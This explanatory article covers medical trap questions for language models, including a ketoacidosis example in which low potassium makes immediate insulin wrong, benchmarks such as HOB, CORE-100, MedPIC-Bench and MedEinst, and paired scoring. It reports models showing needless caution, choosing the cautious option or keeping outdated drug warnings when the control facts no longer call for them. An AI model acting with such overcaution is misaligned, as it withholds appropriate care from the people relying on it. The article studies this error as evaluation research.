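# How reliably language models answer medical trap questions with misleading cue words

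## What a trap question is

A trap question contains a prominent word, phrase or familiar pattern that suggests one answer, and another fact that makes that answer wrong. In medical questions, that fact is usually about the patient, such as a laboratory value, an allergy or a detail of the history. Researchers give these questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test whether a model's answer depends on the whole case or mainly on the part that stands out.

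### An example with insulin and potassium

The following item is an illustration and does not come from a published test.

> A 24-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes has vomited for two days and missed her insulin. She is alert. Her blood glucose is 22 mmol/l, her blood ketones are 4.5 mmol/l, her blood pH is 7.27 and her potassium is 2.8 mmol/l. Her heart and kidneys are healthy, and she is receiving intravenous fluids. What should the doctor do next?
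>
> A. Start rapid-acting insulin at once.
>
> B. Replace potassium first and hold the insulin.

The patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a body short of insulin breaks down fat for fuel and fills the blood with acidic ketones. Insulin stops this process. *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* (Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the current consensus report of American, European and British specialist societies, calls insulin the cornerstone of treatment and recommends starting it "as soon as possible" after diagnosis. Option A also names a suitable kind of insulin. For uncomplicated mild or moderate ketoacidosis, the report accepts injections of rapid-acting insulin under the skin instead of a continuous infusion, and this patient's figures fit the mild category apart from the potassium.

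The potassium is what makes option A dangerous. It helps to take the physiology in order.

1. The patient has already lost a great deal of potassium. High blood glucose drives water and salts out through the urine, and vomiting adds to the loss. Umpierrez and colleagues put the usual deficit at 3 to 6 mmol for every kilogram of body weight.
2. A blood test normally hides this deficit. Acidity and lack of insulin push potassium out of the cells and into the blood, so most patients arrive with a normal or high reading. A reading of 2.8 in spite of that push suggests a deep shortage.
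3. Insulin reverses the flow and sends potassium from the blood back into the cells. The easing of the acidosis does the same, and the kidneys excrete more potassium as treatment proceeds. Levels typically fall by 1 to 2 mmol/l within 48 hours of admission.
4. Heart and muscle cells need a steady difference in potassium between their inside and the surrounding fluid in order to fire and reset. When the level in the blood drops far enough, the heart's rhythm can fail and the breathing muscles can weaken.

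The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the same warning in its *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Humalog, a rapid-acting insulin. It lists respiratory paralysis, ventricular arrhythmia and death as possible results of untreated low potassium. The warning covers all insulins, so a slower one would also be wrong for this patient. The term "rapid-acting" therefore has no bearing on whether she should have insulin yet.

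For potassium levels below 3.5 mmol/l, Umpierrez and colleagues advise giving potassium at 10 mmol an hour and delaying insulin until the level rises above 3.5, so option B is right.

If the potassium is changed to 4.4 mmol/l and every other word stays the same, the doctor no longer has to correct potassium before giving insulin, and each hour of delay leaves the ketoacidosis untreated. The right answer is now option A instead of option B. The doctor still has to monitor potassium because treatment will lower it. This means adding potassium to the intravenous fluid once the level is under 5.0 mmol/l and measuring it again two hours after the insulin starts.

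*Hyperglycemic crises in adults* (Rodriguez Alvarez, San Martin and Morey-Vargas, 2025) compares the 2024 recommendations with those of 2009, when the potassium threshold for postponing insulin was 3.3 mmol/l. A patient with a reading of 3.4 would have received insulin under the old rule but would wait under the new one. If a test item used that value, a model might choose option A simply because the older rule was more common in its training text, and the mistake would look like a failure to notice the potassium. Readings of 2.8 and 4.4 avoid this problem because each gives the same answer under both editions.

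Option B also has drawbacks. *The Clinical Caveat for Treating Persistent Hypokalemia in Diabetic Ketoacidosis* covers patients whose potassium stays low despite treatment and whose acidosis worsens while they wait. The few case reports describe alternatives that include dialysis and insulin at a low rate. Option B is therefore the right next step for the patient in the example, whose potassium nobody has yet tried to correct. It would be a poor rule for every patient whose potassium is still low after hours of replacement.

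### The parts of a trap item

The **cue** is the word, phrase or familiar pattern that makes an option look right. A cue that is one word or a short label, such as "rapid-acting", is a **cue word**. The **lure** is the wrong option that the cue makes look right, here option A. The **overriding fact** is the stated or implied fact that makes the lure wrong, here the potassium of 2.8. Papers on the subject often call the overriding fact a constraint.

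A trap question can have two versions that differ by a small edit. The overriding fact is true in the **trap version** but not in the **control version**.

| | Trap version | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 2.8 mmol/l | 4.4 mmol/l |
| Start rapid-acting insulin at once | Wrong (the lure) | Right |
| Replace potassium first, hold insulin | Right | Wrong |

The control version helps show why a model answered the trap version correctly. The model might have done so because the potassium is low, or because it favours the cautious option in any emergency. Only in the first case would it switch to option A when the potassium is 4.4. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs in the same way from everyday decisions, starting with whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

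The insulin item, like many published items, is weakened by having two cues for the same answer. The word "rapid-acting" favours option A, but so does the familiar pairing of ketoacidosis with insulin. If a model chose option A, a researcher could not tell which cue had mattered without testing a further pair in which the potassium stays at 2.8 and the only change is the deletion of "rapid-acting". Few experiments isolate a single favourable word in this way. Most of the evidence about medical trap questions concerns longer cues, such as a well-known case with one detail altered or a misleading statement inserted into the question.

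Readers follow cues because cues usually lead to the right answer. A **heuristic** is a simple rule that ties a cue to an answer and is often right, such as "faster is better" or "ketoacidosis means insulin now". Umpierrez and colleagues report that only 5 to 10% of patients with ketoacidosis arrive with potassium below 3.5 mmol/l. Someone who always started insulin straight away without checking potassium would therefore, as far as potassium is concerned, get the timing right for at least nine patients in ten. An exam of typical ketoacidosis cases would barely distinguish that person from a careful doctor, but a set of trap questions would do so immediately because it consists entirely of exceptions. For the same reason, a failure rate on trap questions does not estimate how often a model would err on an ordinary ward.

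The overriding fact in a medical item is often a **contraindication**, a condition in which a clinician should not give a drug because the expected harm outweighs the benefit. American labelling law uses the word more narrowly. The 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations reserves it for situations in which "the risk of use clearly outweighs any possible benefit", and under FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) only known hazards qualify, not theoretical ones. The FDA label for the insulin Humalog lists only two contraindications, an episode of low blood sugar and an allergy to the product, and puts low potassium among the warnings. The patient in the example therefore has no contraindication to insulin in the regulator's sense, but in the clinician's wider sense she has one until her potassium passes 3.5. The wider sense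 is the useful one for trap questions, because a test writer who drew overriding facts only from the official lists would miss cases like hers.

### A recorded answer from a model

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. A reasoning model first generates intermediate text, called a **reasoning trace**, in the same way, and then generates the visible answer from the question and the trace together.

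*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) compares 77 models and includes one answer that shows what following a cue can look like. The question comes from MedBullets, a collection of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. A 22-year-old man has trouble breathing after a football struck him in the face. His lips and tongue are badly swollen and his voice is muffled. He has had similar symptoms before. His blood pressure is normal at 120/83, his oxygen saturation is 98%, his lungs are clear and he has no rash. The model must choose the most effective therapy from five drugs or blood products, including epinephrine (adrenaline) and fresh frozen plasma.

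According to the physician's explanation that accompanies the case, the patient's repeated swelling after minor injury suggests hereditary angioedema, an inherited lack of a blood protein called C1-esterase inhibitor. The swollen tongue and difficulty breathing resemble anaphylaxis, the severe allergic reaction for which epinephrine is the standard treatment, but the patient has none of the hives, wheezing or low blood pressure that anaphylaxis typically causes. The physician explains that plasma, which contains the missing protein, or a treatment based on the protein itself works best, and that epinephrine has limited efficacy by comparison.

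Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model that Meta released in December 2024, chose epinephrine. Its stated reason was that the drug "can rapidly reduce the swelling associated with angioedema". The exam writer asked which therapy was most effective and did not mention speed. The cue is therefore the familiar clinical picture, and speed appears only in the model's justification. The answer does not show whether speed influenced the choice, or whether the clinical picture had already made epinephrine likely and the model then generated a plausible reason for it.

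Another line of the same answer is harder to explain as plain ignorance. It mentions that plasma may help in hereditary angioedema by replacing the deficient inhibitor, then rejects it because it is not a first-line emergency treatment. The answer connects the remedy to the disease, but in the text that Merenda and colleagues print, it doesn't connect this patient's history to the disease. The insulin item states the potassium value as a number, whereas the overriding fact here is only implied, and a reader has to infer it from the earlier episodes, the minor injury and the absence of allergic signs.

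Researchers chose this one answer from one model to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The case also lacks a control version, and a good one would be hard to write. To make epinephrine the right answer, an editor would have to add hives, wheezing and a fall in blood pressure and remove the earlier episodes, rather than just change a single number.

The two wrong answers also differ in the harm they can cause. Insulin at a potassium of 2.8 can itself cause a fatal arrhythmia. Epinephrine in the angioedema case does harm mostly because the patient goes without the treatment that works while his airway may keep swelling. A simple accuracy score would count both errors equally.

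### Other kinds of misleading question

Several other kinds of question can lead a model to a wrong answer, and studies of them often appear alongside studies of trap questions.

- A question with irrelevant details contains material that the reader should ignore, such as the colour of the patient's coat, whereas the overriding fact in a trap question decides the answer. Li and colleagues separate their own items from such distractor tests.
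- A question with a false premise takes something untrue for granted, as in "Why does insulin raise potassium?", and the right response is to correct it, while every statement in a trap question can be true.
- A user who asserts a wrong answer ("I'm fairly sure she needs insulin now, do you agree?") adds social pressure to the case, and a model may give way to that pressure even when it would have answered the neutral question correctly.
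- A question that the model lacks the knowledge to answer calls for an admission of ignorance, whereas a trap question is informative only if the model has the relevant rule and could apply it.

Merenda and colleagues describe a test for that last situation, MetaMedQA, a set of exam questions that includes fictional subjects and cases with critical information missing, and offers "I don't know or cannot answer" as an option. For a trap question, the corresponding check is to ask the model for the rule by itself. If a model, asked plainly at what potassium level a doctor should delay insulin in ketoacidosis, cannot produce a figure near 3.5 mmol/l, then its choice of option A shows a gap in knowledge and is only weak evidence that "rapid-acting" misled it. If it produces the figure and still chooses option A for a patient at 2.8, not knowing the rule no longer explains the error.

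## How trap items are written, checked and scored

The insulin question illustrates a trap, but researchers need a large set of items to measure how often models choose the lure. A badly written item or a careless grader can produce errors that look like the models' own. Li and colleagues describe an unusually careful way to prevent this. Their items concern everyday decisions, but most of the design also applies to medicine.

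### The car wash question

In February 2026, a post on the social network Mastodon showed four chat assistants answering a user who wanted to wash a car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. The short distance is the cue, walking is the lure, and the overriding fact is that the car has to be at the car wash. The question leaves this fact out because any driver knows it.

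Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, repeated the question on a larger scale for the company blog of Opper, which sells access to AI models. On one attempt each, 11 of the 53 models chose driving, the correct answer. Over ten attempts, five models chose it every time and 33 never did. A polling platform gave the same two choices to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose driving. More than a quarter of people therefore answered incorrectly in a quick poll, so errors on questions like this are not unique to models.

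Some correct answers relied on reasoning unrelated to where the car was. Perplexity's model Sonar chose driving on its first attempt because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In ten further attempts, it gave much the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk.

A model could also pass the car wash test by always recommending driving when asked whether to walk or drive. Li and colleagues would detect this with their control version, in which the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is the right answer.

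Many tests have no control version. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One category contains questions similar to the car wash question, such as whether to walk or sail to the dock where a boat needs repair. The models averaged 40% on this category. Even without a control version, a score that low shows that the models usually took the lure. A high score would be harder to interpret, since a model could get it by always recommending taking the vehicle.

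### Kinds of cue and kinds of overriding fact

Li and colleagues built two sets of questions. The larger, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts covering a wide range of traps, grouped by the cue that favours the lure and by the fact that makes the lure wrong. In the table below, the everyday examples follow HOB and the medical ones are illustrations.

| | Family | Everyday example | Medical illustration |
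|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Proximity | A place five minutes away | The nearest clinic |
| Cue | Efficiency | The quickest way | A fast-acting drug |
| Cue | Cost | The free option | The cheapest drug of its class |
| Cue | Semantic match | A gas station, for a tyre repair | A "heart tablet", for chest pain |
| Overriding fact | Presence | The car must be at the car wash | The patient must be there for the scan |
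| Overriding fact | Capability | One person cannot carry a sofa | An X-ray cannot show a torn ligament |
| Overriding fact | Validity | The car has a flat tyre | The patient's potassium is too low for insulin |
| Overriding fact | Scope | The gas station does not repair tyres | The pharmacy does not dispense the drug |
| Overriding fact | Procedural | The shop is closed | The patient has eaten before surgery |

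Any cue can in principle be paired with any overriding fact, which gives 20 combinations, and 15 of them produced natural scenarios. For example, a scenario with a fast-acting drug that is contraindicated for the patient combines an efficiency cue with a validity constraint. The drug's speed is a reason to choose it, but a condition for using it safely is not met.

The insulin item fits that description only loosely. HOB items leave the overriding fact unstated, but the insulin item gives the potassium level as a number and omits only the rule that connects it to insulin. Its second cue, the familiar pairing of ketoacidosis with insulin, is closer to a semantic match cue than to an efficiency cue. HOB combines semantic cues only with scope constraints, so it has no items in which a familiar disease-drug pairing conflicts with a contraindication.

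Fourteen models answered each HOB prompt ten times in free text, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers. Mean accuracy on the 142 trap versions was 84.2%, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Accuracy also varied with the kind of overriding fact, from 61.5% when an object had to be present at the destination, to between 81.7% and 91.0% for procedural, scope and capability constraints, and 93.3% for validity constraints.

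The 93.3% can't be used as an estimate for contraindications, because the validity items are about matters like flat tyres, which need no specialist knowledge. The mean on HOB's 12 medical trap items is lower, at 80.0%, with individual models between 69.2% and 96.7%. With only 12 items, each one is worth more than eight percentage points of a model's score. Li and colleagues also warn that the subject areas contain different mixtures of constraints, and no medical expert checked these items. It is therefore unclear whether the medical content itself made the questions harder.

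HOB also contains 19 scenarios with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the same cue. In the car wash family, the car wash is 50 metres away, then a ten-minute walk, then about 2 miles. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, and 12 of the 14 models improved at every step. This is HOB's closest approach to measuring the effect of one favourable phrase, because the overriding fact stays the same while the cue changes. (The paper also varies distance over a much finer range in open models, to study how the cue and the overriding fact combine.)

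However, the comparison is flawed because two miles is far enough to be a reason for driving, so the weak version both removes a reason for the lure and adds a reason for the right answer. A medical item could separate the two effects. Deleting "rapid-acting" from the insulin question would remove the cue without giving the doctor a new reason to wait. Replacing it with "long-acting" would repeat HOB's problem, because long-acting insulin is the wrong kind for an emergency.

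On HOB's control versions, mean accuracy was 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse than on the trap versions. This looks like a habit of choosing the cautious option even when nothing calls for it, but Li and colleagues do not draw that conclusion from HOB because its trap and control versions differ in too many ways. The car wash control, for example, drops a road trip and adds a friend's birthday. Paired versions differ by 10.2 words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the team audited met its later standard for a minimal edit.

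### One changed fact and five raters

That standard belongs to the second set, CORE-100, which contains 100 scenarios with closely matched versions. The paper uses "constraint-heavy action" to mean the option that respects the overriding fact. In medicine, this is usually the cautious one, such as withholding insulin. The main rules for writing a pair are:

- The writer changes only the overriding fact. In one scenario, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. The goal, the question and the two options stay the same.
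- The two versions differ in length by at most two words, and they score at least 0.80 on a measure of character similarity.
- The edit reverses the action that people prefer. If both actions remain acceptable after the edit, the item goes out.
- The constraint-heavy option comes first in 43 scenarios and second in 57, so a model gains little by favouring one position.

Each scenario also has two versions with an extra clause. One states the missing fact ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"), and the other adds an irrelevant detail of similar length about the couch's fabric cover. Comparing the two separates the effect of the information from the effect of a longer question. Compared with the irrelevant clause, stating the fact raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other seven models gained at most 7 points, because most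 of them already got nearly all the trap versions right.

Human raters and auditors decided which scenarios to include. Five raters from a pool of 22 trained volunteers judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. At least four of the five had to agree on the action, no more than one could abstain, and their mean confidence had to be at least 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Two auditors then compared the trap and control versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

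The raters also scored how natural each text sounded. The original plan required a mean score of at least 4.0, but even unedited trap versions averaged 3.96, so the team lowered the minimum to 3.0 after seeing the ratings. The team disclosed this change and made it before any model had answered. The raters still found the prose in CORE-100 somewhat stilted.

Of 141 candidate items, 100 passed. The team froze these in three batches. Before testing a model on a batch, they recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Without this step, researchers could drop items after seeing the models' answers, and a set that keeps only the questions models fail will make any model look bad.

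The insulin pair would easily satisfy the rules on wording, because changing 2.8 to 4.4 replaces one number and leaves the word count unchanged. The rule on raters is harder to apply to medical questions. Volunteers can judge whether a couch is too heavy, but judging whether a potassium level is too low requires clinicians, who will disagree on some questions.

Li and colleagues excluded six candidate items, including some high-stakes medical scenarios, because the overriding fact was only probable or open to dispute. One of these depended on an urgent-care clinic being unable to treat a fracture, but many such clinics treat simple ones. Another concerned mental health, and no small edit produced a natural control version.

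The exclusions make sense for a test that needs one right answer per item, but they limit what a clinician can learn from the results. Many contraindications are matters of degree, and the answer can change with the dose, the alternatives or the edition of the guideline. For instance, *Management of Chronic Uncontrolled Diabetes With Ketoacidosis and Hyperosmolar Hyperglycemic State* uses the older potassium limit of 3.3 mmol/l, so two competent doctors could disagree about a patient at 3.4. A set built to CORE-100's rules would exclude that case and measure performance only on cases with a clear answer.

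Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, avoid relying on raters' preferences by taking each answer from a published rule. Their sources include the Beers Criteria, an American list of drugs that older adults should generally avoid, and official databases on prescribing in pregnancy. They then change one piece of patient information, such as age or kidney function, so that the rule starts or stops applying. Their set, MedPIC-Bench, has 183 questions of this kind and 284 about fixed cases. (MedEinst, a related set, makes paired changes to diagnostic evidence rather than to drug-safety facts.)

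Experts checked every question against its rule, and their initial agreement on whether the questions were valid was 85.3%. Questions that were still ambiguous after discussion were dropped here too. With a published rule, the tester knows where the answer comes from, but experts can still disagree about some questions.

### Scoring both versions together

Suppose a researcher puts both versions of an item to a model many times. Let pA be the share of answers that choose the cautious option in the trap version, where it is right. Let pR be the share that choose the same option in the control version, where it is wrong. (A and R stand for "active" and "removed", the paper's names for the two versions.) **Selectivity** is the difference between them:

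S = pA − pR

A model that always follows the overriding fact has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model whose answers do not depend on that fact has pA = pR, so S = 0 no matter how cautious it is overall. S is negative if the model is more cautious in the control version than in the trap version.

Choosing the cautious option in the control version is **over-application**, which papers also call over-activation. Its rate is pR. The opposite error is taking the lure in the trap version, and its rate is 1 − pA. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

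Balanced accuracy = ½ [pA + (1 − pR)] = (1 + S) / 2

A test with only trap versions reports pA. Subtracting the balanced accuracy from it shows how much such a test flatters the model:

pA − (1 + S) / 2 = ½ (pA + pR − 1) = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

The last bracket is the rate of over-application (needless caution) minus the rate of taking the lure (following the cue). Trap-only accuracy therefore overstates how well a model does when over-application is the more common error, and understates it when taking the lure is more common. The formula also applies to the insulin pair, where the cautious option is to replace potassium and hold the insulin.

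| Pattern of answers | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Trap-only accuracy minus balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds the insulin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Always starts the insulin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Holds it at 2.8, starts it at 4.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Same rates as Claude Opus 4.6 on CORE-100 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |

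A model that always withholds insulin scores 100% on a test made up only of patients with low potassium. It would also wrongly withhold insulin from every patient with a potassium of 4.4, so its balanced accuracy across both groups is 0.50, the same as expected from random guessing.

Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the trap versions in CORE-100, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of its answers to the control versions. This needless caution was concentrated in some scenarios. When Li and colleagues looked at the answer each model gave most often in each version, Opus switched correctly in 81 scenarios and stayed with the cautious option in the other 19. On a single insulin pair, it would probably either switch on nearly every attempt or hold the insulin on nearly every attempt, so one pair is not enough to estimate how often a model would be needlessly cautious over many pairs.

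Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight. Starting insulin at 2.8 can cause a fatal arrhythmia, while an unnecessary delay at 4.4 might do less harm if a nurse notices it within the hour. A hospital might reasonably want to give the first error more weight, and would then have to report pA and pR separately rather than S alone.

Hou and colleagues use a stricter score, the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. If a model is right 80% of the time on each version, and its results on the two versions are independent, its selectivity is 0.60 and it gets both questions right in 64% of pairs. A model that always chooses the cautious answer gets no pairs right.

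### Results on paired questions

Li and colleagues ran CORE-100 on ten models in July 2026. Each model answered every version, including the trap and control versions, seven times. It had to begin each answer with A or B, which a simple program could read.

| | pA (trap) | pR (control) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
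| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

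All ten models over-applied the constraint more often than they missed it, so scoring only the trap versions would have overstated every model's performance and changed the ranking. Opus scores best on the trap versions but comes fourth on balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 drops the most because it chose the cautious option in nearly a third of its answers to the control versions. The team also tested prompts meant to reduce errors, and paired scoring changed the conclusions about some of them.

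Only DeepSeek V4 Pro has a higher selectivity than the human raters, but the human figure of 0.867 is too favourable because scenarios were kept or dropped based on the raters' own answers. An item passed only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version, so their selectivity on every item kept is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. New raters might read the scenarios differently and would probably score lower. The 95% confidence intervals of the four best models all include even the current human figure, so the evidence that those models are less selective than people is weak.

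For medicine, the breakdown by type of overriding fact matters more. Pooled over the ten models, pA was 0.73 for presence constraints, which include the car wash scenario, and 0.995 for validity constraints, the type closest to contraindications. For validity constraints, pR was 0.215. On everyday questions of this type, the models almost never followed the misleading cue, and nearly all their errors were needless caution. A test with only trap items would have shown almost perfect performance. This analysis is exploratory and covers 21 scenarios, but a similar imbalance appears with real drugs.

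In MedPIC-Bench, Hou and colleagues tested 28 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a dozen models specialised for medicine. The misleading cue is a familiar link between a drug and a risk rather than a favourable word. The models averaged 57.7% when the patient's details made a safety rule apply and 37.1% when the details made it stop applying. Of the 28 models, 25 did worse in the second situation. Models often mentioned the changed detail in their explanations but kept the old warning in their final answers. On average, they got both answers right in 20.0% of pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%.

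These percentages are much lower than those on CORE-100, partly because the scoring is stricter. On CORE-100 the model chooses between two options, but on MedPIC-Bench it must select exactly the right set of drugs. A wrong answer in the second situation might be a different mistake from repeating the old warning, so the 37.1% figure does not directly give a rate of over-application.

### Problems specific to medical items

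A model can miss a contraindication because it never learned that fact. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) tests five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,800 facts about drugs and diseases. The largest model scored 18.3 percentage points higher than the smallest on what a drug treats, but only 5.0 points higher on when a drug is dangerous. When a passage stated the contraindication, the models used it as well as they used a stated benefit. These are small, older models, and the gap may be narrower in current ones. Even so, the result strengthens the case for asking about the rule in a separate question, and for running a version of the item that states the rule, as CORE-100 does with its extra clause.

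A test can also present a situation that would never arise in a clinic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of whether medical answers stay reliable when the input changes. Two physicians judged whether a clinician could plausibly ask each study's test questions in routine work. They rated the tests plausible in 11 studies, implausible in 19, and mixed in three.

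In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, the problem was deceptive intent, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong option is correct or hiding instructions in an image. Three studies used material that no clinical process would produce, such as notes with key medical terms blanked out by artificial markers. One study changed a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex, without a clinical reason. False information did not count against a study if it could have come from a patient's faulty memory or a mistake at handover and the user was trying to clarify it.

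The insulin pair does well by this standard, because doctors see patients with either potassium level and would ask what to do next. A trap about a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy needs more care, and its control version should keep the same woman and change her pregnancy test result, since changing her to a man would invite the objection about basic attributes. Chang and colleagues still consider implausible tests useful as stress tests to find the worst a model can do, but a failure rate from such a test can't be used as an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Their search ended in September 2025, so it misses the paired sets from 2026.

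The answer options can also reveal the answer. *Management of hyperkalemia* includes a teaching question that could make a good trap. The patient has very high blood glucose and a raised potassium reading, and one option is a drug that lowers potassium. That option is a lure, because the body as a whole is short of potassium and the drug could push the level too low. The right answer is a small dose of insulin with fluids. But this is also the longest option, about 50% longer than the next longest, so a student who always picks the longest answer would get it right.

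Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured in *MedQA-MM* how much clues in the wording of answer options help models on medical questions that come with an image. They lengthened one or two wrong options in 306 questions whose right option was the longest, without changing the right one. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points on average across 17 model configurations. Removing conspicuous words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.50 points, and removing telltale phrases about location or direction lowered it by 4.77. In a separate test with 13 configurations, models given only the options, without the question or image, chose correctly 29.71% of the time, compared with about 22% expected from guessing.

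Lengthening the wrong options lowered the score of the small Qwen3.5-2B by 10.7 points and that of GPT-5.4 by only 1.8, which is within the margin of error. Length may not explain the whole drop, because rewording can also make a wrong option more believable. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of length in another way, by shortening the right option and showing the models only the answer choices. The models then picked the right option 6.79 points less often.

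The insulin item has similar faults. Its option B is ten characters longer than option A, and it names potassium, which hints at which blood result matters. The pair protects against the length difference, because a model that preferred the longer option would choose B in both versions and have a selectivity of zero. But a model might still switch correctly between potassium values of 2.8 and 4.4 only because option B mentioned potassium, and then miss the same value in a real chart. Rewording option B as "Treat another problem before insulin" would remove the hint and bring the two options within two characters in length.

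The grader can record errors that the model didn't make. Researchers often have another language model grade free-text answers, with a note on what the item tests. Li and colleagues took 480 CORE-100 answers that a program had already scored from the chosen letter and had GPT-5.4 grade them twice. In one round, GPT-5.4 received only the question, the right answer for that version and the response, and its grades matched the program's on all 480. In the other round, it also received the overriding fact from the trap version, even when it was grading a control answer.

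With that note, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct control answers as wrong. It still graded the other versions perfectly, so checking only the trap versions would have missed the problem. The true error rate on the control versions was 20% (24 of 120 answers), but this grader would have reported 99%. Similarly, in the insulin pair, a grader with the note "potassium is low, so insulin must wait" might mark a model down for starting insulin at a potassium of 4.4. A grader of free-text medical advice therefore needs a separate answer key for each version, with the overriding fact only in the key for the trap version.

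## Medical cases altered so that the familiar answer is wrong

One of the two cues in the insulin question is the familiar pairing of ketoacidosis with insulin. Some trap questions rely on familiarity alone. The whole case looks like one that textbooks and exams repeat, but one changed detail makes the usual answer wrong.

Such questions invite a mistake that psychologists call the **Einstellung effect**, which is holding to a familiar solution when a detail of the problem calls for another. Abraham Luchins described it in 1942, using puzzles about measuring water with jars. People who had practised one long method kept using it on later puzzles that had a much shorter solution. Luchins knew where the habit came from because he had just taught it, but researchers studying a language model have to assume that its habit comes from patterns in the training text, which they usually can't inspect.

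### One changed detail and a different diagnosis

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases, with a control version and a trap version in each pair. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen, and someone in his family has had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the control version, he has had one himself, and the right diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the trap version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein), and the right diagnosis is pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lungs). The model in the published example answered "pneumothorax" both times.

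The formal definition covers exactly this pattern. Let c be the control case, t the trap case and D the right diagnosis for the control case. A model f shows the Einstellung effect on a pair if

f(c) = D and f(t) = D

The first condition excludes models that could not diagnose the ordinary case. The second excludes models that give a third diagnosis for the trap case, which is also an error but does not show that the model is sticking with D. The main score, the bias trap rate, is the number of pairs that meet both conditions divided by the number that meet the first.

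Chen and colleagues built the pairs in four stages.

1. **Filtering.** They started with 226,814 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patients that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. They kept cases in which the right diagnosis and its strongest rival were less than 0.5% apart.
2. **Narration.** A language model turned each list of symptoms and history into a first-person account.
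3. **Rewriting.** A language model found the detail that separates the right diagnosis from its rival and replaced it with one typical of the rival, taken from the DDXPlus knowledge base. The rest of the case stayed the same.
4. **Checking.** GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each trap case, and at least two of them had to agree that it pointed to the rival diagnosis.

Four physicians then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% acceptable.

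Chen and colleagues describe the control case as a typical presentation, but their filter selected cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely. This may be why even GPT-5 got only 54.3% of the control cases right.

The example is also weak because a previous clot makes an embolism more likely but does not rule out a pneumothorax in a young smoker with a family history of one. A doctor would want a scan before diagnosing either. Li and colleagues did not allow overriding facts that were only probable in CORE-100, and that rule would probably have excluded this pair.

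The table shows results for seven of the 15 language models tested, all available by late 2025, and for a remedy called ECR-Agent. The last two columns are percentages of the control cases that the model got right. The final column is the second column of figures divided by the first.

| | Right on control (%) | Right on both (%) | Kept the old diagnosis (%) | Switched to the right one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
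| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 46.1 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29.5 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 | 15.9 |
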